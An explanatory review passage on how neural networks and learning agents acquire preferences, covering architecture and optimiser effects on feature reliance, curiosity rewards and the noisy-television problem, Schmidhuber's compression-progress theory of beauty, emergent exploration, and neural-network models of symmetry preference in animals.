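The clearest evidence against an explanation based only on the order in which features are learned comes from an experiment by Lampinen and colleagues. They trained convolutional networks with and without residual connections to report the colour, texture and shape shown in each picture. Both kinds learned colour fastest and shape slowest. The networks without residual connections represented colour most strongly, as one would expect if only order mattered, but the ResNets represented shape most strongly.

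That reversal supports the architectural view, but it doesn't mean that ResNets always favour shape. In pictures with three objects, where the networks also had to judge whether two of the objects matched, both kinds of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. Because all these networks had to report every feature correctly, the results show how strongly they represented each feature. A network that could solve its task using any one of the features might rely on a different one.

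### Finding networks without gradient descent

If a network works well on new data mainly because of its architecture, it should be possible to find such a network without gradient descent. One version of this idea, the *volume hypothesis*, holds that among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that work well on new data take up far more space than those that work badly. Almost any search would then find a good one.

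In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) first confirmed that networks can fit their training data and still generalize badly. They did this in a toy problem by deliberately training small networks to fit 11 training examples and fail on five test examples. Ordinary training doesn't produce such networks. They then tried several methods that don't use gradients, including one that guesses random weights until a network gets every training example right. They report that, with small training sets, these methods achieved test accuracy comparable to that of *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the usual version of gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small batch of examples.

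Guessing is practical only for small problems. If there were two possible labels and each guess had an even chance of getting each example right, fitting 10 examples would take about a thousand guesses and fitting 50 would take about 10¹⁵. A bias towards simple functions improves these odds when the labels follow a simple rule, but guessing still quickly becomes impractical as the number of examples grows.

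*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) extends Valle Pérez and colleagues' comparison from the seven-input network to a series of standard networks and datasets, again measuring how often training and random sampling find each function. The two frequencies again agreed closely. The paper concludes that SGD isn't the main source of inductive bias, though it also describes smaller differences between the optimisers' results and the random-sampling prediction.

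These experiments remove gradient descent but keep the architecture, so a further test is to change it. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues report that the result of Chiang and colleagues holds with a different loss function, but not when they switch to their network that has no preference between slow and fast waves. The success of random guessing therefore seems to depend on an architecture that makes simple functions common.

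The volume hypothesis may not hold for every architecture or every amount of data. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model that represents a table of numbers as a product of other tables. The paper proves that guessing gives worse results on new data as the model gets wider, and better results as it gets deeper. According to the paper, this is the first standard case in which guessing is provably worse than gradient descent.

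In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest that earlier experiments gave conflicting results because their training sets differed in size. They estimated how many weight settings of a binary network (one built from two-valued numbers) give each combination of training and test accuracy. Gradient-based learning did better than random sampling, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. This would explain why random sampling did poorly in some studies with few training examples. Training set size may not be the whole explanation, though, because Chiang and colleagues found the two methods comparable on small training sets.

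Most of this evidence concerns accuracy, and two networks can be equally accurate while using different features. Scimeca and colleagues studied preferences more directly. In their experiments, colour and other simple cues were no more useful than the alternatives, but far more weight settings relied on them. Choosing at random among all the settings that fit the training data would therefore usually produce a network that relies on a simple cue.

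### The same data with a different optimiser

Random sampling suggests that the optimiser has a secondary role, but it may still determine which of two features a network learns when both work. The recent popularity of Muon, an optimiser that trains some networks much faster than the alternatives, has made this easier to study.

Muon treats the update to each weight matrix as a set of patterns with different strengths and makes all the strengths equal before applying it. If ordinary gradient descent would change one pattern by 4 units and another by 1, Muon changes both by the same amount. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, explain what a simplified version of this does in the two-layer linear network, which under gradient descent learns strong patterns first and weak ones later:

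| | Time to learn a pattern of strength s | Strength 4 compared with strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Proportional to 1/s | Takes a quarter as long |
| Simplified Muon | Proportional to √s | Takes twice as long |

Simplified Muon learns both patterns at the same speed and finishes the weaker one first, because there is less of it to learn. It also avoids the saddle points that cause plateaus.

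Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether this affects which features more realistic networks use. They trained convolutional networks on images of handwritten digits, each with one extra bright pixel whose position identified the digit. They then tested the networks on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit. The network trained with SGD agreed more often with the handwritten digit, and the one trained with Muon agreed more often with the pixel. Because the architecture and the training data were the same, this strongly supports the view that training can decide the preference.

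But the result depended on the pixel's brightness. The researchers compared the highest accuracy that each optimiser reached, at any point in training, on images without the pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was dim, and Muon did better when it was bright. Their explanation is that SGD gives the stronger feature a head start. If the digit is stronger, this protects the network from relying on the pixel. If the pixel is stronger, the head start increases that reliance, and Muon's more even learning helps.

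Learning one thing at a time can also help a network find what different tasks have in common. In another experiment, a linear network received the numbers 1 to 4 in seven different codes and sent its answers to seven different outputs. The correct answer was the same whichever code or output was used. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of code and output. The network trained with SGD learned a shared rule that also worked for the other 35 pairings. The one trained with simplified Muon fitted the 14 training pairings but did badly on the rest.

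Yunis tried training with Muon, which gives weaker patterns a larger share of each update, but the network still ignored the photographs. The patterns that Muon evens out are in the updates to the weights, and they needn't correspond to features that a person would recognise. Telling a car from a truck probably requires combining many of these patterns, whereas detecting one bright pixel requires very few.

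### How long the starting weights matter

The random-weight argument describes a network before training, so we need to know how much of that initial state survives training. Das and colleagues also varied the size of the starting weights with other optimisers. Accuracy on new images varied by 26.5 percentage points across these sizes with slow, plain SGD, but by only 4.3 with Adam and 4.0 with Muon. The architecture, images and learning rate were the same each time.

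Training for longer didn't help SGD. Increasing the number of passes through the data from 300 to 5,000 left the spread essentially unchanged. Das and colleagues propose that SGD forgets its starting weights in proportion to

(sum of the squared learning rates over all steps) / (batch size)

The *learning rate* sets the size of each step, and the *batch size* is the number of examples used to calculate that step. Because the formula squares the learning rate, a tenfold increase has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in training time. Batch size matters in two ways. Increasing it from 16 to 128 means an eighth as many steps for the same number of passes through the data, and each step causes an eighth as much forgetting.

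Applying the formula to their main settings, with the first row for batches of 16 set to 1, gives this comparison:

| Learning rate | Batch size | Forgetting predicted by the formula | Spread in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 0.016 | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 1 | 22.8 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 1.6 | 23.8 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 100 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 156 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 10,000 | 4.5 |

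Settings with similar predictions have similar spreads, even though their learning rates differ by a factor of ten. On the same scale, the 5,000-pass run multiplies forgetting by only about 17.

A penalty on large weights narrows the spread faster. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a strong enough penalty, the spread fell to 0.3 points for both batch sizes. Das and colleagues conclude that a trained network's bias is its architecture's bias, filtered by training. Their experiment varies only the size of the starting weights and measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show that the networks relied on different features.

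### What the results rule out

How much a network relies on a feature depends on more than how well that feature predicts the answer. When Hermann and colleagues amplified a feature, their networks' reliance on it changed, even though the optimal classifier stayed the same. The training data, including the availability of each feature, don't fully determine a network's preferences either, because SGD and Muon led to opposite preferences on identical images.

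Two results also rule out a fixed preference built into the architecture. ResNet-18 relied more on a circle when the circle was larger, and ResNets represented shape most strongly in one task but not in another. But the comparison between linear and ReLU networks shows that the architecture affects how much a given change in the data matters.

The order of learning can't be the whole explanation either. Teaching the hard feature first still left the easy one ahead on the standard measure, and the ResNets learned colour first but represented shape more strongly. These results are consistent with a weaker claim, that learning a feature earlier gives it an advantage that other factors can outweigh.

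In general, a preference can't be divided into separate shares for architecture, training and data. In the experiment with the bright pixel, changing from SGD to Muon made the network better at reading digits at some levels of brightness and worse at others, so even the direction of the optimiser's effect on shortcuts depends on the data.

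## The view that learners should seek what they can still learn

The explanations so far take the training data as given. A system that can act also affects which data it gets, so it needs a way to choose what to attend to next. Researchers who build curious machines treat curiosity as a preference that guides this choice, and many think a learner should prefer material on which it can still improve. This is mainly a proposal for designing learners, but some researchers also offer it as an explanation of human curiosity and taste.

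The usual method is to add an *intrinsic reward*, which a learner computes from its own state of knowledge instead of from success at an outside task. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total at each step as

total reward = outside reward + β × intrinsic reward

where β sets how much curiosity counts. Intrinsic rewards help most when outside rewards are rare. An agent that scores only at the exit of a maze gets no guidance until it first reaches the exit, and curiosity can lead it to explore in the meantime. But the addition also changes what the agent is trying to do. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an intrinsic reward that never fades can keep an agent from the best solution to its original task.

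### Five kinds of intrinsic reward

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, compare the main candidates:

- *Novelty* rewards a learner for meeting things it has rarely met before. A common version pays 1/√n for the nth encounter, which is 1 for the first, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth.
- *Prediction error* rewards it for meeting things it predicts badly. If it gave a probability p to what then happened, the error is −log₂ p bits.
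- *Information gain* rewards it for changing its beliefs. It is the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over all the possible explanations, where q is an explanation's probability before the observation and p its probability afterwards. If four explanations were equally likely and an observation rules out two of them, the gain is 1 bit.
- *Learning progress* rewards it when its errors on some material fall.
- *Compression progress* rewards it when the total description length falls, including the bits needed to state the model.

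Learning progress and compression progress can differ. Suppose a learner uses 1 bit to describe each of 1,000 observations, and then finds a rule that reduces this to 0.3 bits. If the rule takes 200 bits to state, the total falls from 1,000 bits to 500. If it takes 800 bits, the total rises to 1,100. The learner makes the same learning progress in both cases, but makes compression progress only in the first.

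The choice between error and progress makes a bigger practical difference. Suppose a learner visits three sources of data four times each, with these invented errors in bits:

| Source | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 | Total error | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flips | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Learnable sequence | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

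A learner that seeks prediction error prefers the coin, and one that seeks learning progress prefers the sequence. Novelty doesn't distinguish the three sources if the learner only counts its visits to each. Information gain from the coin is zero if the learner already knows the coin is fair. Otherwise, the learner gains information from the early flips, but even once it knows the coin is fair, its error is still 1 bit per flip.

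The table also shows two weaknesses of learning progress. On the first visit, the coin and the sequence have the same error, so the learner must spend time on both to find out which it can learn. After the fourth visit, the learner's most recent gain on the sequence is 0.2 bits, although there is nothing left to learn.

### The noisy television

The coin is a simple example of the *noisy-television problem*. Random static on a screen is always unpredictable, so an agent that seeks prediction error may watch it indefinitely without learning anything.

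The best-known experiments on this are in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as their only reward. Most of the environments were Atari video games. The experimenters recorded the game scores but didn't train the agents on them. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because in some games an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive.

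One version of the agent, driven by curiosity alone, scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, though in some games the curious agents did worse. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as the game goes on. Losing the last life brings back the original wall, which the agent already predicts well, so it avoided losing. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity and high scores go together partly because game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next.

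This version of the agent had some protection against noise because it predicted only certain features of the image, not every pixel. The features came from a network that learned to work out which action the agent had taken from the pictures before and after it. Representing things the agent can't affect, such as static on a distant screen, does little to help with that task. To get around this protection, the experimenters put a television in a three-dimensional maze and let the agent control it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this as giving the agent a remote control. The noise now depended on the agent's actions, so the features included it, and the agent could keep rewarding itself without making any progress.

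*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) quantifies the reward that an agent can get from noise if it is rewarded for prediction error. Its test environment is a grid of 900 cells, half of which always show the same picture. Each of the others shows 200 random binary pixels, which change on every visit. The best guess for a random pixel is 0.5, so the prediction error in these cells can't stay below √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, however long the agent trains. The agent can therefore keep collecting that reward on every step.

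### What later methods changed

Several later methods try to separate ignorance, which more data can reduce, from randomness, which it can't:

- *Random network distillation* asks the agent to predict how a second network, with fixed random weights, will respond to the current picture. The correct answer depends only on the picture, so it contains no randomness of its own. But static that never repeats still supplies new pictures.
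- *Ensemble methods* train several predictors and reward the agent when they disagree. The predictors disagree about unfamiliar material, but after enough static they should all predict the same average grey.
- Other methods estimate how much of the error is due to noise and subtract it.

According to Hou and colleagues, methods like these tend to need either strong assumptions about the environment or a great deal of data before they can filter out noise reliably, so noise dominates the early exploration. Their own method, Learning Progress Monitoring, rewards improvement directly:

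intrinsic reward = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

Halving the error gives a reward of about 0.69, whether the error falls from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.04 to 0.02. Static gives almost no reward because the error hardly changes. A second network estimates the previous model's error from how large that model's errors usually were in similar situations. Without this averaging, the reward could be negative when the previous model's prediction happened to be accurate, even though the new model had learned something.

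Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this reward is at least a fixed positive multiple of information gain, so it is zero only when information gain is zero. The theorem gives only a minimum, so a less informative observation could still receive a larger reward, although they describe the reward as rising with information gain. In experiments with added noise, their agents explored more of a three-dimensional maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents using earlier methods.

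The idea is much older. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) starts its history with a 1990 system that rewarded prediction error. A 1991 system instead rewarded improvements in the predictor, and used a separate network to forecast those improvements. A 1995 version rewarded information gain. In a 1997 version, two programs bet against each other on the results of experiments, so each gained from regularities that the other hadn't yet discovered.

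### Rewards that can favour learning less

Even a reward for learning may not lead an agent to the most informative experience. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) studies agents that maximise their rewards perfectly, so poor training cannot explain the failures.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. When the machine starts, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. In play mode, the display stays on and responds to button presses with digits and random colours, following a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode, so inspection gives it strictly more evidence about the machine.

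Agents that maximise prediction error choose play because the colours stay unpredictable. Agents that maximise a standard novelty reward over 64 or more steps also choose it. *Empowerment*, a reward for influence over future observations, favours play too, because the buttons still have an effect in that mode.

Information gain favours inspection as long as earlier rewards count for more than later ones. If the agent weights all rewards equally and adds them up for ever, every way of behaving earns the same total of 2 bits. An agent that skips inspection can earn the 2 bits by waiting, since a long silence makes a later ring very unlikely. But no finite silence rules out a later ring, while inspection would have settled the question at once.

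An agent's choices also depend on how its reward measures a change of belief. Suppose there are 16 equally likely possibilities, described by four unknown bits. The agent can either learn all four bits at once or learn only three, one at a time. If the reward is information gain, the first option yields 4 bits and the second yields 3. Another reward adds up how far each probability moves. Learning all four bits at once raises the true possibility from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other fifteen to zero, for a total of 1.875. Learning a single bit always moves the probabilities by a total of 1, so learning three bits separately yields 3. An agent that maximises this second reward will therefore learn three bits instead of four.

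Viteri and colleagues also construct a case in which an agent can make the most compression progress and still miss available evidence. The case depends on fixing the description language before choosing the set of possible worlds. They leave open what happens if the compressor is given that set from the start.

### Beauty and interestingness

Schmidhuber uses compression progress to explain taste as well as exploration. His ideal agent stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. Whenever it finds one, it gets a reward proportional to the number of bits saved, and it learns to choose actions that lead to more of these rewards.

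In his theory, beauty depends on the observer and on what the observer knows at the time. Among things the observer treats as comparable, the most beautiful is the one with the shortest description. (At one point Schmidhuber writes that beauty is proportional to the number of bits needed, but his examples make clear that he means fewer bits.) Interestingness is the rate at which beauty is increasing:

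beauty = −(bits the observer needs to describe the thing)

interestingness = rate of change of beauty

For the learnable sequence in the table, the bits fall from 1.0 to 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Beauty therefore rises with every visit, while interestingness is 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and then zero, so the sequence is at its most beautiful when it is no longer interesting. Schmidhuber contrasts a dark room with a screen full of white noise. The dark room is easy to compress and the noise is impossible to compress, but both are boring because the observer can't make further progress on either.

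Schmidhuber applies this to faces, music and jokes. If we remember faces by how they differ from a typical one, then a face close to the typical one takes few bits to store and should look more beautiful. We have nothing more to learn from a song we have just heard ten times, and we can't quickly learn the patterns in one whose rhythm and harmony are completely strange to us. We should prefer music in between, and which music that is depends on what we already know. He therefore rejects earlier theories that looked for one ideal ratio of order to surprise. He thinks this also explains why people who have studied Schönberg's twelve-tone music tend to enjoy it more.

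The theory is an appealing account of how a machine could acquire tastes, because nobody has to specify which songs or pictures it should like. Those preferences follow from its experience and its method of learning, although a designer still has to build in the general drive to compress.

The evidence in Schmidhuber's paper is mostly anecdotal, including his own delight at learning to juggle and two drawings he made from simple geometric rules. He suggests testing the theory by having people learn to predict sequences and report how much they enjoy it, to see whether enjoyment peaks when their predictions are improving fastest. The theory ranks beauty only among things an observer considers "comparable", but it doesn't explain how the observer decides which things those are. Without that restriction, a blank canvas would be more beautiful than any painting. Schmidhuber also deliberately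 leaves out pleasure from other sources, such as a song's association with a first kiss, so his "beauty" covers only part of what people mean by the word.

A simpler option is to reward order itself instead of progress towards it. Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023) did this with a simulated robot arm and a set of blocks in *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*. They noticed that robots seeking novelty rarely build anything and tend to throw and flip objects instead, because small differences in a throw lead to very different results. They therefore added a reward for arrangements that repeat the same spatial relations, measured by low *entropy* (the average number of bits needed to specify which relation occurs). Three blocks at positions 0, 1 and 2 along a line have distances of 1, 1 and 2 between them, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits. Blocks at 0, 1 and 3 have distances of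 1, 2 and 3, which gives 1.58 bits, so evenly spaced blocks get a higher reward.

This, combined with a reward for exploring what its model couldn't yet predict, led the robot to build towers and other regular structures during free play. It also became much better at assembly tasks it hadn't trained on. Order was an explicit goal, though towers were not, and the choice of spatial relation affects which patterns count as orderly. Sancaktar and colleagues consider compression progress an excellent curiosity signal in principle, but say it isn't clear how to predict it efficiently.

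### Predicting progress before paying for it

A learner can find out how much progress some material offers only by training on it, and it can't train on everything. It therefore needs to estimate the remaining progress in advance, which is the problem Herrmann and Schmidhuber address.

Training another network to make the estimate is difficult because the right answer changes as the learner improves, each example may require a whole training run, and it is hard to tell which data caused an improvement. Some researchers instead ask a language model what people would find interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber look for evidence in the history of progress on the material itself.

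They imagine a learner that combines a new object with everything it already knows, then searches for a shorter description of the whole. The object might be random noise, or contain a pattern of its own, or throw new light on something the learner had already stored. The search considers more and more complex models. Suppose it has reached models of t bits, and that the last one to bring a real saving had m bits. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call t − m the *stagnation length*, and show that under two of the three assumptions they consider about the world,

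chance of a further saving ≈ 2^(−(t − m))

Ten more bits of fruitless searching therefore reduce the chance by a factor of about a thousand. The formula omits a factor that can grow with the length of the data, so it is more informative about long stagnation than about short delays. In this theory, how recently the last saving occurred matters far more than the size or number of past savings. Many practical methods instead rely on the size of the latest improvement.

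How much progress remains to be found depends on what kinds of objects the world contains. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider three *priors*, which are assumptions about how probable each object is before the learner sees it:

- Under the length prior, objects arise as if someone had typed bits at random. Most have no pattern, and even when there is a further saving to find, it is only about 2 bits on average.
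- Under the algorithmic prior, the random bits are a program and the object is its output. This makes objects with hidden patterns much more common.
- The speed prior also starts with random programs but gives less weight to slow ones. Further progress then has almost no chance, because a quick search would already have found any pattern that a fast program could produce.

The difference between the first two priors depends on the gap between the shortest description found so far and t. If the gap is 41 bits, a further saving is about 40 times as likely under the algorithmic prior. The saving is also about ten times as large (around 20 bits instead of 2), so the expected progress is about 410 times as great. A learner's judgement of what is interesting therefore depends heavily on the kind of world it assumes.

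These results assume running times that no physical computer could reach. To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every short program on three very different computing systems. They ran about 120 million programs on 2-tag systems, in which a program repeatedly rewrites a string of letters; about 34 million on Rule 110, which updates a row of cells according to the states of their neighbours; and about 2.3 billion in BF, a programming language with only eight instructions, of which they used seven. They stopped each program after at most 100,000 steps.

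Whenever several programs produced the same output, the researchers could check whether a longer search would have found a shorter program. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last progress, the less progress remained on average. More progress remained under the algorithmic prior than under the length prior, as predicted. Under the speed prior, more progress remained than the theory predicted, especially for Rule 110, where programs need some time to produce anything complicated and very fast ones don't exist.

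This is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on one particular computer or on impossible running times. But the objects were outputs of tiny programs, and a neural network learning from photographs or text may behave differently. The canary network, for example, learned its strong pattern, then hardly improved for a long time before learning the weak one. A learner guided only by recent progress might have given up before learning the weak pattern. Herrmann and Schmidhuber themselves expect a longer history to matter for things like weather and living organisms, where each discovery tends to reveal new puzzles.

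### Whether people track learning progress

Hou and colleagues took the idea for their method from a study of people by Ten and colleagues (2021), who let participants choose freely among several learning activities and then compared mathematical models of their choices. The models that fitted best included learning progress. Participants' choices also depended on how often they were getting answers right, not only on how fast they were improving. The result makes learning progress a plausible part of human curiosity, but a model can predict people's choices without describing how they make them.

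People also have a kind of curiosity that none of the five rewards captures well. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, discuss *specific curiosity*, the desire for one particular piece of information. Someone reading a detective story might come across a dark splash on a wall and want to know how it got there. Her curiosity ends when she finds the answer, and learning as much information about something else wouldn't satisfy it. Learning progress can help explain why she chose to read instead of doing a crossword, but it doesn't identify the fact she wants to know.

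Specific curiosity can also produce more lasting preferences. The reader doesn't reread the book after finishing it, but she may go back to the shop that sold it. Ady and colleagues built a simple agent that behaves similarly in a grid world. When something makes it curious, it heads for the place that will satisfy its curiosity, and over time it comes to prefer places where it tends to become curious. The agent learned this longer-term preference from experience, although its designers specified the short-term drive.

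### Whether curiosity can arise on its own

In most of these systems, a designer wrote curiosity into the reward. A designer can instead search for a reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguished an agent's fitness from the rewards it learns from. They tried many reward functions, let an agent learn from each one during a simulated lifetime, and kept those that led to the highest fitness. This is roughly what evolution does with animals. In one of their simulations, only eating added to fitness, but the search could favour reward functions that also rewarded the agent for opening boxes.

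In *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms*, Alet and colleagues (2020) searched among short programs that compute intrinsic rewards and found some that did at least as well as published designs. A search with another goal can therefore produce a curiosity-like drive that no one wrote down. In both studies, though, researchers chose the components the search could combine, which limited the kinds of drive it could find.

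Schmidhuber thinks real learners should have curiosity from the start because they have limited computation and often go a long time without outside rewards, though he accepts that an ideal learner with unlimited computation would discover for itself when curiosity helps. The same argument could explain why evolution would give curiosity to animals.

Exploration can also appear without any separate reward for it. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a transformer to choose among three simulated slot machines. It estimated the value of each action from its recent history, and always took the action with the highest estimate. The machines' chances of paying out stayed the same for a random number of episodes and then changed. The researchers compared the agent with *Thompson sampling*, a standard method that draws a plausible value for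 each option at random and then picks the highest, so that it tries uncertain options more often. A score of 0 means no better than random choice, and 1 means as good as knowing the best machine in advance:

| Average number of episodes before the machines changed | Reward-seeking agent | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 |

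The agent's score also depended on memory, falling from 0.704 to −0.052 when Rentschler and Roberts reduced its history from 1,024 *tokens* (units of input) to 32. They conclude that exploration can emerge from reward-seeking if the environment stays the same for long enough and the agent remembers what happened.

These scores are only indirect evidence about exploration. If the machines change after almost every episode, even a very good explorer has little chance to use what it finds, and Thompson sampling also did badly in that case. The agent's behaviour provides more direct evidence. One version of the agent varied its choices at first and became more consistent with experience. In a grid world, agents visited a wide range of squares in early episodes and later concentrated on routes to the goal.

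Rentschler and Roberts had expected that an agent would explore only if its training took later episodes into account. On the slot machines, agents explored about as well when training ignored later episodes. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the network's value estimates varied with the details of its history, almost as if drawn at random, and that this accidentally approximated Thompson sampling. They haven't shown this mathematically. In the grid world, ignoring later episodes reduced the score from 0.670 to 0.408, so the accidental effect seems to be a poor substitute in longer tasks. The researchers also trained the agents on data generated by random actions, so the agents didn't have to collect their own.

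Another way to get exploration from rewards alone is to let the learner try again. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.6 and another gives either 1 or 0, with equal chances. With a single try, the first is better on average. If the learner can try both and keep the better result, it can expect 0.8, so the risky option becomes worth trying. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) bases a training objective on the value of retrying under uncertainty. In Craftax, a large open-ended game environment, this objective performed about as well as a carefully tuned standard method that has a bonus for varied behaviour.

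In these last two studies, the agents explored because exploring led to reward. Rentschler and Roberts report that some of their agents found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring, although they could still have learned more about the grid. An agent that valued learning for its own sake might have kept exploring. A clearer test would be to offer a reward-trained agent something it could learn but never use, and see whether the agent still spent time on it.

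## The view that taste is a by-product of perception

A system might acquire preferences just by learning to recognise things, without the reward for learning that gives curious agents their preferences. To recognise birds, for example, it has to respond to birds it has never seen, so its strongest response may be to something outside the examples it learned from. If the system approaches whatever it responds to most strongly, it will prefer this unfamiliar thing, although nobody trained it to.

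Biologists developed this idea to explain animal ornaments. According to *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, Darwin assumed that the females of many species have a sense of beauty but never tried to explain why. The paper argues that mechanisms for recognising signals have unavoidable biases, which influence how the signals evolve.

### Networks that came to favour symmetry

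In 1994 Enquist and Arak, and separately Johnstone, used small neural networks to argue that a preference for symmetry could arise even if symmetry indicated nothing about a mate's quality. The usual explanation is that the preference helps animals choose healthy mates. Stress and faulty genes tend to make an animal's left and right sides grow slightly unequally, so symmetry could indicate quality.

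Bullock and Cliff (1996) describe and repeat Enquist and Arak's simulation in *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models*. An artificial retina had 7 × 7 cells, each with a red, a green and a blue receptor. These 147 inputs fed 15 hidden units, which fed a single yes-or-no output unit. The network had to output yes for one coloured pattern of 5 × 5 pixels, the signal, and no for other patterns. Every pattern appeared in nine positions and four orientations, giving 36 views.

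The simulation didn't use gradient descent. It made small random changes to the network's weights and kept those that raised this score:

score = average response to the signal − average response to the other patterns

It then changed the signal's colours in the same way, and went back and forth between the two. Symmetry arises as follows:

1. An irregular signal looks different after each quarter turn, so the network has to say yes to 36 different images.
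2. A signal that looks the same after a quarter turn produces only nine different images.
3. The network has few units, so it learns to recognise nine images more reliably than 36.
4. A random change that makes the signal more symmetrical therefore tends to raise the score, and the simulation keeps it.
5. The network adapts to the new signal, and the cycle repeats.

In 20 runs by Bullock and Cliff, the final signals were significantly more symmetrical than random ones, although the score didn't include symmetry. The final signals were also brighter, but this may be partly an artefact of how the simulation kept colours within their allowed range.

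Johnstone trained a network to imitate the way a female bird recognises males. According to India Environment Portal's *Body balance*, the network favoured the most symmetrical ornaments and also longer tails. When one male was more symmetrical and another had a longer tail, its choice depended on which difference was larger. A network can learn to prefer symmetry without seeing anything rotated. Random accidents of growth make some males larger on the left and others larger on the right, so the average male is symmetrical. A network that responds most strongly to the average of its examples will therefore favour a perfectly symmetrical male, even if every male in its training was slightly lopsided.

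In both simulations, researchers can read the preference directly from the network's output. That output only identifies a pattern as the signal, so calling it a preference depends on the simulations' assumption that something acts on it, as a female bird does if she mates with whichever male she recognises most readily.

### Whether the preference depends on the set-up

In *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* (1995), Dawkins and Guilford objected that such small networks may not recognise patterns as real animals do. Animals probably have a different way of recognising a pattern from many angles, so the preference for symmetry might be an artefact of how the modellers set up their networks.

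Bullock and Cliff tested one part of the set-up by showing each pattern in 16 orientations instead of four, because real objects turn through every angle, not just quarter turns. A complex pattern that looks the same after a quarter turn usually looks different after a sixteenth of a turn, whereas a plain one doesn't change. The signals became much more uniform, tending towards a single bold colour. Even when a run started with a perfectly symmetrical signal, that design didn't survive. Adding mirror images to the training made no significant difference.

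A plain square is symmetrical only trivially, whereas the markings that Enquist and Arak wanted to explain are both symmetrical and complex. Bullock and Cliff conclude that the networks' hidden preference was for uniformity, and that the unnatural choice of rotations had made this look like a preference for symmetry. The network's random starting weights partly determined which bold colour won. In some runs, the signal started as one solid colour and evolved into another.

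These results count against the claim that recognition inevitably favours complex symmetry, but not against by-product preferences in general, since the networks still came to favour something nobody had specified. But changing the viewing angles changed what they favoured, just as the maze agents' choices depended on which colour channel they used.

The preference isn't universal among real animals either. Ligon (1998) found no evidence that female red junglefowl, the wild relatives of chickens, pay attention to symmetry when choosing mates. The females used the male's comb size, which didn't correlate significantly with asymmetry in any of several measured traits.

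### Tests on trained birds

In 2002 Jansson and colleagues trained chickens to peck at lopsided crosses, some biased to the left and some to the right. The chickens then preferred symmetrical crosses. Swaddle, Che and Clelland point out two problems with this experiment in *Symmetry Preference as a Cognitive By-Product in Starlings* (2004). The chickens had seen symmetrical images early in training, and only the symmetrical crosses were new in the final test, so the chickens may just have preferred something new.

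Swaddle and colleagues designed their own experiment to avoid both problems. Starlings fed from dishes with printed patterns underneath. Patterns of two unequal bars marked ordinary food, and random dots marked bitter food. One group learned with bars taller on the left, one with bars taller on the right, and one with both. A fourth group had no training. In the final test, all the food was good and all the patterns were new. Half the patterns were symmetrical, and the bars in the other half differed by 5%.

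A bird that generalises from everything it has learned should choose the pattern that is closest, on average, to those it was trained on. The birds trained on both sides had learned differences of 2.5% and 7.5% in each direction. A symmetrical pattern is 2.5, 2.5, 7.5 and 7.5 percentage points from these four kinds, an average of 5. A 5% pattern is 2.5, 2.5, 7.5 and 12.5 points away, an average of 6.25, so these birds should choose the symmetrical pattern. For a bird trained only on left-biased patterns, the average is 5 for the symmetrical pattern and 2.5 for the left-biased 5% pattern, so it should choose the left-biased one.

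The birds trained on both sides visited symmetrical patterns more often than the untrained birds, which had no preference, but the effect was small. Across the three trained groups, 57% of visits went to the pattern closest to the average of the training set, compared with 50% by chance. Each group had only seven birds. The birds trained on one side also failed to show a clear preference for lopsided patterns. Swaddle and colleagues suggest that these birds may have memorised individual patterns instead of generalising, because their training set was less varied.

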